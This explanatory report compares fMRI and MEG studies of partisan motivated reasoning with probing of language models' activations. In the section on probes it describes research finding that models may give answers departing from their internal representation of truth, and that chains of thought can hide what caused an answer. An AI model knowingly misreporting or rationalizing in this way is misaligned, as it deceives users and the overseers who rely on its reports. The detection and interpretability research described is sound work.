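# Brain imaging of motivated reasoning and self-deception, compared with probing of language models

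## What is being compared: motivated reasoning, brain scans and probes

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be accurate, steers their reasoning towards it. Psychologists have long studied this by changing what people want and recording what they conclude. Neuroscientists later began to look for it in brain scans. More recently, researchers have looked for something comparable in language models, the systems behind chatbots, by examining the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

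Suppose a committed supporter of a politician reads that he promised in March to leave a public pension fund alone, then voted in September to draw it down. An experimenter asks her to rate how far the vote contradicts the promise, on a scale from 1 to 7. She answers 2, while most people with no stake in the matter answer 6. (Westen (2006), in *Neural bases of motivated reasoning*, scanned American partisans on roughly this kind of task around the 2004 election.) She may have skimmed the line about September, taken it in but given it no weight, or seen the contradiction and declined to say so.

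Most work on motivated reasoning still starts from a distinction that the psychologist Ziva Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People with accuracy goals want the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, while people with directional goals want a particular answer. On Kunda's account, both kinds of goal work by influencing which beliefs and strategies a person brings to the problem. People with an accuracy goal use the strategies they consider most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use the ones they consider most likely to give the answer they want.

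Kunda proposed that people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they can build it. The bias enters when they search for evidence. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls more of her successes than her failures, finds the resulting case convincing, and doesn't notice that she could also use what she knows to argue the opposite. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this.

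Experimenters mostly create these goals by changing the instructions or the surrounding information. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. To encourage accuracy, experimenters ask participants to weigh the information evenhandedly, or warn them that they will have to justify their opinions. To create a directional goal, they tell participants where their party's leaders stand, or warn them that they will have to justify their party affiliation.

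In the 1970s critics objected that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could also come from ordinary inference by people with different starting beliefs. This objection matters for the brain studies as much as for the questionnaires. The supporter may have followed this politician for years and found him consistent, and she may have good reason to think that the newspaper misquotes him. Given that prior (what she believed before the new evidence, including how far she trusts its source), she might reasonably give a rating of 2 without her wishes influencing it. Kunda replied that the dispute had dragged on because researchers had not looked at the mechanism, which is also the best argument for brain imaging.

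Self-deception, a related idea, is forming or keeping a welcome belief against one's own evidence. Theorists disagree about whether a self-deceived person must also hold the opposite, unwelcome belief.

### Three stages at which an answer can bend

The contradiction could have been lost at any of three stages, which are encoding, readout and report. In encoding, the supporter's brain activity carries information about the evidence. In readout, she uses that information to form her judgement. Her report is what she says, which may differ from what she privately concluded.

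She would answer 2 to the original question whether the bias was at encoding, readout or report, but other tests could help distinguish them. If the bias is at encoding, she should later have trouble recalling what the politician did in September. If it is at readout, she should be able to recite both statements and still see no real conflict. If it is at report, an anonymous form or a payment for candour should move her answer towards 6. None of these signs is conclusive. She could have encoded the September vote and forgotten it by the time of the memory test, and a payment might make her think again instead of making her confess.

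Behavioural work offers one clue about timing. Kunda reviewed experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the information. Telling them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgement, had no effect. Kunda concluded that accuracy goals act on the initial encoding and processing of information. That seems right, but people often form a judgement while they are still reading, so a late warning could also fail because readout is already over. The experiments also concern accuracy goals, and a directional goal might act at a different stage.

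Neuroscience has its own version of the line between encoding and readout. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use the example of a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Call the apple's ripeness *s*, the neural response *r* and the decision *b*. The response is sensitive to ripeness if someone could infer the ripeness from it, and they measure this as

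$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}$$

Here *H(s)* is the uncertainty about ripeness before anyone looks at the brain, and *I(s;r)* is how much looking reduces it. We use "encoding" to mean sensitivity. If half the apples are ripe, *H(s)* is one bit, and a response that removes 0.2 bits of that uncertainty has a sensitivity of 0.2.

Readout corresponds to what Pohl and colleagues call functionality, which means that later processes, and eventually the decision, use the information in *r*. This is a causal claim, so sensitivity cannot establish it. Activity can spill over from an area that contributes to the decision into a neighbouring area that does not, and the neighbour will then carry information about both the apple and the decision. Researchers can partly address this problem by estimating intersection information, the part of the information about the stimulus in *r* that also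 informs the behaviour. A stronger test is to change *r* directly while keeping the apple the same, and see whether the decision changes.

Their example also shows a second problem. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be the ripe ones, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Similarly, if the contradictory statements in a political study are also the more embarrassing ones, a response to embarrassment will look like encoding of the contradiction.

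### What the scanners measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, rather than the firing of neurons itself, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. According to *Evaluation of Task-Related Brain Activity*, voxels are about 3 to 4 mm across, and the response to a brief stimulus is about 3 seconds wide and peaks 5 to 6 seconds after the stimulus. Finer scans exist, but a better scanner won't remove the delay because it comes from the blood supply. If the supporter registers the September vote in half a second and dismisses it in the next, the scanner picks up practically one response.

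Unlike fMRI, magnetoencephalography (MEG) is better at measuring timing than location. It picks up the magnetic fields that neuronal currents produce outside the head, millisecond by millisecond, so it can in principle separate an early response to the words from a later one tied to the judgement. *Localization of MEG human brain responses to retinotopic visual stimuli* explains that locating the sources is harder because there are vastly more possible arrangements of them than the few hundred sensors, so the measurements alone cannot determine which arrangement is correct. Analysts therefore have to add assumptions. Published figures for MEG's spatial resolution can look as good as those for fMRI (*Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* gives 2 to 5 mm), but they probably describe what the method achieves when those assumptions hold.

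Researchers can learn little from either signal alone, because a living brain is always active. They therefore use contrasts, in which they subtract the activity during one task from the activity during another. The two tasks have similar inputs and responses but differ in the mental step that links them. For the supporter, one task might be reading about her own candidate's contradiction, and the other reading about an equally blatant one by a public figure she has no feelings about. Any region more active during the first task is somehow related to the difference between the two.

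The activity could go with any part of the difference, since her own candidate is also more familiar, more interesting and more upsetting. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* explains that a contrast can show that a mental process comes with activity in a region, but this doesn't justify inferring the process from the activity, which is known as reverse inference. The strength of a reverse inference depends on how often the region is active for other reasons. As an invented example, if a region is active in 80% of moments of distress and 40% of other moments, and the probability of distress was 50% beforehand, seeing the region active is some evidence of distress but raises its probability only to 67%.

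### Decoding a pattern

A traditional contrast usually averages activity over a region, which can hide differences between voxels. For example, three voxels might respond with strengths 5, 1 and 3 to a contradiction, and 1, 5 and 3 to a consistent pair of statements. The mean is 3 in both cases, so the region shows no difference in average activity, even though the two conditions produce distinguishable patterns.

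Decoding uses such patterns. Guassi Moreira and Silvers (2025), in *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, describe it as the reverse of the usual fMRI analysis, which predicts a voxel's activity from the condition. Decoding predicts the condition from many voxels at once. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, set out the steps. Each trial is a point in a space with one dimension per voxel. Researchers train a classifier on part of the data to find a boundary between the two conditions' points. They then test it on the trials they held back, repeat the process with different trials held back, and average the results. If the average accuracy is above chance, the patterns differ between the conditions.

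Ritchie and colleagues argue against a further inference that many researchers draw, that if a classifier can extract information from brain activity, the brain represents that information. They call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false because researchers usually don't know what information the classifier is using. In their best example, most cells in the visual area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while under half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Yet fMRI classifiers decode motion better from the primary visual cortex. The likely explanation is a bias in how the responses are laid out across the tissue, which makes decoding easier but has little to do with where the brain processes motion.

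If researchers have excluded confounds such as embarrassment, a successful decoder is evidence that brain activity encodes the information, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the brain uses it. A failed decoder supports even less, because the neurons may carry the information at a scale too fine for the voxels to resolve.

### Probes in language models

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind practically all current language models, each token has a long list of numbers attached to it, and a stack of layers updates this list in turn. Each layer adds to the list and doesn't replace it:

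$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(\ldots)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector at some token on entry to layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and starts again.

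Many models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text may not show how the model reached the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered A to a multiple-choice question, but answered B when the researchers added a tag to the prompt marking B as correct. A second language model read the chain of thought and failed to detect that the tag had changed the answer. A chain of thought therefore counts as report, because the model outputs it and it can omit what caused the answer, much as the supporter's explanation of her 2 might.

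A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from the model's activations, usually from the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Mirtaheri and Belkin use a more flexible, non-linear kind, and they train and test it on separate sets of questions so that it can't succeed by memorising them. Probing is the same method as brain decoding, with activations in place of voxels. The recording is far better than a brain scan because the researcher has every number at every layer and token, without the delay or noise of measuring blood flow. As with brain decoding, though, a probe that detects the contradiction in the residual stream shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it to produce its answer.

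Researchers often report probe results as an AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negative cases score 0.7 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean the probe labels 90% of cases correctly.

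### Where the scanning analogy comes from

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) made an early explicit comparison between probing and brain scanning, and may be where the comparison began. Its approach comes from a debate in cognitive neuroscience over whether to explain cognition through connections between individual neurons or through patterns across whole populations of them. Zou and colleagues thought research on the insides of neural networks had concentrated on the first kind of explanation, so they set out to provide the second.

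They named their reading method Linear Artificial Tomography, called its outputs scans, and described its three steps as similar to those of neuroimaging. First they design a stimulus and a task, such as a prompt that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a passage and ends just before stating it. Then they record the activations, by default at the last token. Finally they pair up the recordings, take the differences, and find the direction along which these differences vary most. To score a new passage, they measure how far its activations point in that direction. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough. The method became popular, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as foundational.

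The neuroscientists' worry about decoding also applies to probes of language models. Zou and colleagues tested their method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under the standard scoring, which takes whichever answer the model finds most probable, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model got 29.9% right. Scores computed from its activations picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time. Zou and colleagues attributed the low standard scores largely to the model knowingly giving answers that departed from its internal concept of truth. In this report's terms, they claim that the model encodes the truth well but reads it out or reports it badly, and their evidence is mainly that the truth can be decoded. Their own results suggest that part of the gap comes from how the model was tested, because the same model reached 59.2% when prompted to describe in words how true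 each answer was.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zou and colleagues are more careful, writing that reading activity patterns gives evidence only of correlation. They recommend stimulating or suppressing a pattern to test whether it causes a behaviour, and removing it, as in lesion studies, to test whether the behaviour needs it. To test whether the pattern is sufficient, they recommend removing the concept altogether and putting only the pattern back. These tests take some programming on a language model with open weights, but they are much harder on brains. Most of the direct interventions that Pohl and colleagues cite as evidence of functionality were invasive experiments on monkeys.

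## Scanning partisans as they judge threatening information

In the three months before the 2004 US presidential election, the psychologist Drew Westen and his colleagues at Emory University scanned 30 committed Republicans and Democrats while they judged whether public figures had contradicted themselves. The group presented the results as the first neuroimaging evidence of motivated reasoning. Ten years after they published, a team in Los Angeles instead argued with people inside the scanner and measured how much they changed their minds.

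### Seven slides about Bush, Kerry and Tom Hanks

Each participant worked through 18 sets of slides, according to Clark (2006), in *Westen*, an article in the university's newspaper. Six sets concerned George W. Bush, six concerned John Kerry, and six concerned politically neutral men such as the actor Tom Hanks. Mixing Memory's *Motivated Reasoning II* (2006), a blog post that quotes the study's unpublished manuscript at length, gives the order of the slides in a set:

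1. An initial statement, usually a quotation from the man in question.
2. A second statement, suggesting that his words and actions were inconsistent.
3. A prompt to consider whether they were inconsistent.
4. A rating of how far the participant agreed that they were, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).
5. An exculpatory statement that explained the inconsistency away.
6. A prompt to consider whether the inconsistency was smaller than it had first seemed.
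7. A rating of how far the participant agreed with that, on the same scale.

Sightline's summary of Westen's book *The Political Brain* includes one of the Kerry sets. In it, at the time of the first Gulf War, Kerry tells a constituent who opposes the war that he shares those concerns and voted to give sanctions more time. A week later he tells another constituent that he has supported the president's response unequivocally from the start. The researchers fictionalised the statements but kept enough real material for them to sound authentic.

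On average, partisans rated the opposing candidate's contradictions close to 4 and their own candidate's close to 2. In a figure legend reproduced by MindBlog (2006), Westen's group described these responses as mirror images because Democrats saw Bush's contradictions but not Kerry's, while Republicans did the opposite. Democrats and Republicans rated the neutral figures similarly. Molenberghs and Louis (2018), in *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, add that partisans more readily accepted an excuse for their own candidate.

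This mirror image is the study's most solid result. If Kerry's contradictions had been milder than Bush's, Republicans would have rated them as milder too, so the reader's party must matter. But partisans also start with different beliefs about each man's honesty, so the ratings alone can't show whether they judged by what they wanted to be true or by what they already believed. The averages also don't show how ratings varied between sets. A Democrat who strongly disagreed that Kerry had contradicted himself in four sets, and strongly agreed in the other two, would average 2.

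The group ran four imaging contrasts between kinds of slide. Mixing Memory describes three of them and says only that the other was more complicated and agreed with the first two.

| Slides compared | Regions with more activity |
|---|---|
| Own candidate's contradiction, minus a neutral figure's contradiction | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex and nearby medial areas, anterior cingulate, posterior cingulate, precuneus, inferior parietal cortex |
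| Own candidate's contradiction, minus his exculpatory statement | Left lateral inferior frontal cortex, left insula, inferior orbitofrontal cortex, precuneus, parahippocampal gyrus and hippocampus |
| The prompt to consider the contradiction (slide 3), minus the contradiction itself (slide 2) | Anterior cingulate, left inferior parietal cortex, ventral striatum; the insula and lateral orbitofrontal cortex became less active |

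The group found no extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes that neuroscientists link with deliberate reasoning and conscious efforts to suppress emotion.

Molenberghs and Louis report two comparisons that suggest the participant's stake mattered, and that contradictions or politicians in general don't produce the same response. The medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate response to the participant's own candidate did not appear when the researchers compared the opposing candidate with the neutral figures. The insula responded more to a contradiction than to an excuse, but this difference did not appear for the neutral figures. However, an effect that is significant in one condition but not in another isn't yet evidence that the conditions differ. To show that they do, researchers have to compare the two effects directly.

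### What the retellings added

Emory University's press release *Partisans May Hear State of the Union Speech Differently* (2006) reported that the brain's "cool reasoning parts" had shown little response, unlike its emotional areas. Dick Meyer of CBS News went further in his column, writing that the men had not even activated the thinking parts of their brains.

Mixing Memory objects that this misreads a subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex rises by 10 units when a Democrat considers a contradiction by Kerry and by 10 units when he considers one by Tom Hanks. The difference is zero, so the map is blank there even though he used the region both times. The study found that judging one's own candidate needed no detectable *extra* activity in this region. The maps also don't divide as neatly into hot and cold as the press release suggests,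 because the left inferior frontal cortex, which did respond, is also part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Journalistic carelessness doesn't fully explain the claim of a blank map for thought. Clark quotes Westen as saying that "none of the circuits involved in conscious reasoning were particularly engaged", and Meyer replied under the blog post that his column had pleased Westen. The published abstract says that motivated reasoning is qualitatively distinct from reasoning without an emotional stake, which is a strong conclusion to draw from the lack of a difference in one region among 30 people.

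The most common summary is that partisans detected the contradiction and then rewarded themselves for explaining it away. The Association for Psychological Science's *This is Your Brain on Politics* gives a confusing version of this, describing partisans in the same paragraph as unable to see their own candidate's contradiction and as detecting it without letting it affect their opinion. These would be different failures, because in the first partisans never encode the contradiction, while in the second they encode it but it plays no part in readout.

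The first contrast can't show which of these happened. Both slides contain a contradiction, so any activity that reflects detecting one should largely cancel out, leaving the difference between responses to a man the participant plans to vote for and to a film star. The second contrast is more useful because it keeps the candidate constant. It indicates that partisans' brains responded differently to bad news about their candidate than to an excuse for him. The excuse always came later in the set, so the order could explain some of this, but the neutral sets had the same order and didn't produce the insula response. Partisans therefore seem to have registered something unwelcome, but the contrast doesn't show whether they registered that Kerry's two letters contradict each other.

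The evidence for a reward is weaker. It comes from the last contrast in the table, which the authors themselves treated as exploratory, and the abstract of the published paper doesn't mention the ventral striatum at all. There are several problems with it:

- Slide 2 delivers news and slide 3 asks a question, so the participant goes from reading to preparing an answer. That change could affect the striatum by itself. Mixing Memory's account mentions no matching comparison for the neutral figures, which would help to rule this out.
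- Because the blood response is slow, some of the response to slide 2 would arrive during slide 3 unless the slides were well separated.
- Participants didn't give a rating until slide 4. Nobody knows whether they had already reached the conclusion for which they were supposedly rewarding themselves.

The Association for Psychological Science reports that the striatum responded when participants read the slide offering an excuse. According to Mixing Memory's description of the manuscript, the response came two slides earlier, before the excuse appeared.

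Clark reports that Westen compared the partisans' reward response to addicts getting their fix. The ventral striatum responds to drugs, but Mixing Memory points out that it responds to any rewarding experience, including correctly classifying a chair as a chair. Clark also quotes Westen's claim that partisans get "massively reinforced" and that their beliefs become calcified. To test for reinforcement, researchers would need to check whether the people with the strongest striatum response held on to their candidate more firmly afterwards. These contrasts cover a single session and include no such measure.

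Westen told Clark that the bias probably arises outside awareness. In a column about the study, Michael Shermer presented this as a finding, writing that the scans show where confirmation bias arises and that it is unconscious. Sightline was more careful in its summary of Westen's book, writing that nobody knows whether the distress was conscious.

### Arguing with liberals in a scanner

Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, measured how much people's beliefs changed, which Westen's group had not done. They recruited 40 people from the Los Angeles area who called themselves liberal and took a strong interest in politics. Each strongly agreed with at least eight political statements, such as "Abortion should be legal", and at least eight non-political ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb".

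In the scanner, participants read a statement for 10 seconds and then five challenges to it for 10 seconds each. They pressed a button when they had read and understood each one. The original statement then reappeared, and they had 12 seconds to rate their belief in it from 1 to 7.

To make the challenges as compelling as possible, the researchers often exaggerated or distorted the truth. For example, to challenge the statement that the US should cut its military budget, they claimed that Russia has nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States. In fact, Russia had about 1,740 active warheads in 2013 and the United States about 2,150. After the session, participants received a sourced account of the facts.

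Belief in the political statements fell by 0.31 points on average, against 1.28 points for the non-political ones. Belief changed least for the statement about abortion and most for the one about Edison. In a follow-up questionnaire an average of 48 days later, the 34 participants included in the analysis were still 0.20 points below their starting level on the political statements and 0.75 points below on the non-political ones. So even committed liberals shifted slightly on politics, and part of the shift lasted for weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that partisans can learn very little.

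Participants may have changed their minds less on political statements because they were protecting those beliefs, but they may also have had good reason not to change. Someone who follows politics might know roughly how many warheads Russia has, and she would be right to ignore the challenge. Participants probably knew more about the political topics, had met similar arguments before, and may have had replies ready. The non-political challenges may also have been more persuasive. Kaplan and colleagues raise most of these explanations themselves. People who found the challenges more credible did change their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.49), but participants rated credibility only once, for the whole set of challenges, so we can't tell whether they found the political ones less believable.

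Another difference is that most of the political statements are about what ought to happen, while most of the non-political ones are about checkable facts. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that this explains their scans. They cite Howlett and Paulus's *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, in which the posterior parietal cortex was more active for testable beliefs. If testability explained Kaplan's result, the non-testable beliefs should have produced more activity there.

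Kaplan and colleagues first compared brain activity during political and non-political challenges. Political challenges produced more activity in the default mode network, a set of regions including the precuneus, posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex that tends to be active when people turn their attention inwards. Non-political challenges produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. They then compared statements by how much people resisted changing their minds about them. Challenges to the more resisted statements produced more activity in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and less in the left orbitofrontal cortex. The most resisted statements were mainly political, so this analysis partly repeats the first.

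The third analysis compared participants with one another. Those who changed their minds less had more activity in the amygdala and the dorsal anterior insula. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these structures may signal threats to deeply held beliefs as they might signal threats to physical safety. The correlation is with belief change on the non-political statements, such as those about Edison and multivitamins, because political beliefs changed so little that there was hardly any variation to analyse. Kaplan and colleagues also note that neither structure was active in the group as a whole while people read the challenges, and that neither appeared in the comparison of political with non-political challenges.

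### From an active region to "emotion" or "identity"

Westen's group inferred emotion regulation from activity in certain brain regions, and Kaplan's group inferred identity and threat in the same way. Both are reverse inferences, which Russell Poldrack criticised in an influential 2006 paper. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes the standard example of how such inferences can go wrong. Early work found that the anterior cingulate responds to conflict between mental processes, and many researchers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work found that physical or mental effort activates it even without conflict. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* adds that it also responds to gaining and losing rewards.

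Researchers have in fact given quite different meanings to the regions in these two studies:

| Region | Reading by Westen's group | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate | Mainly emotion | Resolving conflict (Molenberghs and Louis); effort (*When fixing problems kills personal development*) |
| Posterior cingulate and precuneus | Moral evaluation and judgements of forgivability | Thinking about oneself, or retrieving memories (Kaplan and colleagues) |
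| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Deliberate reasoning, suppressing emotion | Cognitive flexibility (Kaplan and colleagues) |

Insula activity is just as hard to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues cite work linking the anterior insula with uncertainty, but also Howlett and Paulus's finding that insula activity rose with people's *certainty* that a statement was true or false.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. If *E* is the hypothesis that someone is having an emotional reaction and *A* is the observation that the insula is active, then

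$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(\text{not } E \mid A)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(A \mid \text{not } E)}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the insula is active in 60% of tasks that provoke emotion and in 40% of tasks that don't, a ratio of 1.5. Someone who thought emotion 50% likely before the scan should think it 60% likely after seeing the insula active. If the amygdala were also active, with the same ratio, and the two regions were independent, the odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. But the regions are closely connected, so the amygdala's activity would raise the probability by less.

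For the default mode network, the difficulty is that the main rival explanation predicts the same activity. Suppose there are three possible explanations of what liberals do when they read a political challenge:

| Explanation | Probability before the scan | Chance of default mode activity | Probability after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| They think about their identity | 40% | 80% | 46% |
| They recall familiar counter-arguments | 40% | 80% | 46% |
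| Neither | 20% | 30% | 9% |

The scan is evidence that identity or recall is involved, but it does not help distinguish between them. Stronger activity or more participants would not change that.

The best defence of both teams is that they predicted much of what they found, which is much harder than explaining an activation after seeing it. Kaplan and colleagues expected the default mode network to respond to political challenges, partly because in earlier studies they had found similar activity when people considered religious beliefs and values they refused to compromise on. They also tested two alternative explanations. One was that the political challenges used more social language, but social words made up 5.07% of those challenges and 5.35% of the non-political ones. The other was mind-wandering, which also activates this network. Participants took longer to respond to the political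 challenges (4.98 seconds against 4.74), and Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against mind-wandering, presumably because slower responses left less spare time for it. This is only partly convincing, since mind-wandering might also slow people's responses.

Westen's group predicted the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate activity too. According to Mixing Memory, they also expected reduced activity in areas such as the lateral prefrontal cortex, but they report only that activity there did not increase.

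*When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that rejecting every reverse inference is overly pessimistic. That seems correct, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* rightly emphasizes how selective a region is for the process in question. A prediction made in advance is good evidence if the rival explanations predict something else. Kaplan's prediction is fairly good evidence against the idea that political beliefs are nothing special, but poor evidence against memory retrieval as an explanation. Kaplan and colleagues concede that the default mode activity might come from retrieval. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, published in 2025, makes a similar complaint about brain imaging of moral judgement, where Joshua Greene and colleagues had also sorted regions into emotional and cognitive ones. It endorses an earlier verdict that such scans are an extremely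 weak test of the theory if the regions aren't specific to emotion or cognition.

Fixing this requires a different kind of study. *Motivated explanation*, a review of how motives affect the explanations people accept, recommends changing specific emotions in a controlled way and combining scans with people's reports of what they felt. Kaplan's participants rated how credible and how challenging the arguments were, but not how upset they felt.

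### Thirty men and forty liberals

Westen's participants were all men, half of them strong Republicans and half strong Democrats, according to Shermer. The manuscript that Mixing Memory quotes has 28 men, aged 22 to 55, so the group apparently added two before publication. About 15 people per party is enough to detect the large difference in ratings, but it would miss many real differences, so the finding that the two parties' brains responded alike to the neutral figures doesn't deserve much weight.

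Kaplan's sample was balanced by sex but politically one-sided and young, with an average age of 24. The researchers say they don't know whether the results would apply to conservatives or to people with milder views. The political imbalance matters more than usual because earlier studies have reported a larger right amygdala in conservatives, and the amygdala is one of the two structures on which the result about emotion is based.

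The correlations in that result are 0.36 for the amygdala and 0.35 for the dorsal anterior insula. With 40 people, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.61, so the true correlation could be close to zero or quite strong. In a sample this size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so if the true value were 0.2, every significant positive correlation would overstate it by more than half.

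Kaplan and colleagues also tested four regions, the amygdala and three parts of the insula. Two of the correlations were significant, but their p-values, calculated from the correlations, are about 0.02 and 0.03, and neither would survive the simplest correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Within the insula, only the dorsal anterior part reached significance, but the other two parts had correlations in the same direction (0.29 and 0.26), so there is little reason to think the dorsal anterior part is special.

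Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, pointed out that high-profile studies often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality measures, higher than the limited reliability of either measure should allow. One way to get such figures is to search the brain for voxels that correlate with a trait and then report the correlation in those same voxels. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this well-known problem in their analysis of the amygdala and insula by taking the regions' boundaries from existing maps, and they found modest correlations. Their second analysis did search the whole brain, and they warn that its scatter plots only illustrate the result and don't test it independently.

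Later work has usefully extended these designs, but it can't replace direct replication. *Neural Predictors of Changes in Party Closeness after Exposure to Corruption Messages* (2021), for example, used fMRI to study sympathisers of conservative and liberal parties who saw advertisements exposing corruption in their own party. Unlike Kaplan's study, it includes both sides, and it tracks how close people feel to their party. Because its material and outcome differ from those in the earlier studies, it can't confirm or refute the regions that Westen and Kaplan reported.

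### Whether anyone encoded the bad news

Neither team tried to decode the content of what people read. The contrasts average over all the contradictions by one candidate, or all the challenges to one type of belief, which discards whatever distinguishes one statement from another. The contrast could look the same whether a Democrat's brain carried a complete record of Kerry's two letters or only a vague sense that someone was attacking Kerry.

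The other evidence about encoding is indirect. Kaplan's participants pressed a button to say that they had read and understood each challenge, but this is only self-report, and they could have understood a sentence without remembering it for the next minute. Westen's participants read an explicit question on slide 3 about whether the candidate's words and actions were inconsistent, so they almost certainly noticed that someone was alleging a contradiction. But a participant who had skimmed the second letter could still have rated the contradiction as 2 without working out what it was.

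The ratings don't show where the bias arises either, because a Democrat could answer 2 whether the bias was in encoding, readout or report. Greater insula activity is compatible with all three, since reading an attack, dismissing it and knowingly giving a false answer could each be unpleasant.

A more direct test would be to train a classifier to distinguish contradictory from consistent pairs of statements about neutral figures, then apply it to statements about the participant's own candidate. If it worked equally well there, the bias would probably lie in readout or report. If it worked worse, the bias might lie in encoding, although a change in how the brain responds to a familiar politician could also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Westen's original slides could not support this test because every set contained a contradiction and there were only six sets for each target.

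## Partisans watching the same political footage

Westen's and Kaplan's groups averaged brain activity over repeated trials. That doesn't work for a campaign advert or a debate, where each moment happens only once, so researchers who scan partisans watching real footage compare the viewers with one another. They test whether activity in a brain region rises and falls more closely together in people from the same camp than in people from opposite camps.

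### How intersubject correlation works

The method is called intersubject correlation, or ISC. Researchers record activity in one region throughout a video and correlate one viewer's time course with another's:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)(x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the activity in viewer *i*'s region at moment *t*, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the video. A value of 1 means that the two time courses have the same shape, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In this invented example, three people watch the same clip:

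| Viewer | Activity at five moments |
|---|---|
| Ann, liberal | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 |
| Ben, liberal | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 |
| Carl, conservative | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 |

Ann's and Ben's activity correlates at 0.9. Carl's correlates at 0.1 with Ann's and 0.3 with Ben's, an average of 0.2, so the same-camp correlation is higher by 0.7. All three viewers have a mean activity of 3, so comparing average levels would not have revealed this difference. Differences in real data are much smaller, often below 0.1.

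A difference in attention can produce a higher correlation within camps than between them, even if both camps understood the video the same way. Suppose the footage drives the region in the same way in everyone, but liberals follow it closely while conservatives are bored. Say each liberal's activity correlates at 0.7 with this common signal and each conservative's at 0.3, and the rest is unrelated noise. The correlation between any two viewers is then the product of their values, which is 0.49 for two liberals, 0.09 for two conservatives and 0.21 for a mixed pair. The same-camp average is 0.29, which is higher than the mixed-pair correlation.

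Researchers can partly control for differences in attention by checking each camp separately. If conservatives were bored, for example, their brain activity would match that of liberals better than that of other conservatives. But the check fails if each camp pays more attention to its own side's videos and the researchers pool videos from both sides, because people in both camps would then match their own camp better than the other.

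### Immigration videos in California

For *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content* (2020), Leong, Chen and colleagues scanned 38 people from the Stanford community while they watched 24 videos about immigration, 35 minutes in total. The videos were news clips, campaign adverts and speeches, from liberal and conservative viewpoints. The researchers asked about six policies, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and split the participants at the median into a liberal-leaning and a conservative-leaning group. They then correlated each viewer's brain activity with the average of the other viewers in the same group and with that of the opposite group.

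They reasoned that if political attitudes change what people look at or listen to, the groups' brain activity should already differ in the primary visual and auditory cortex, where sights and sounds first reach the cortex. If attitudes only change how people interpret the same sights and sounds, the activity should differ only in later regions.

The groups diverged only in the left dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the general area that Kaplan's group had linked with resistance to changing one's mind. Viewers in both groups responded more like their own group than the other there, so boredom in one group can't explain the result, although closer attention to one's own side still could. In the primary visual and auditory cortex, people responded very similarly whatever their politics. If anything, they matched the opposite group slightly better, but the differences were not significant.

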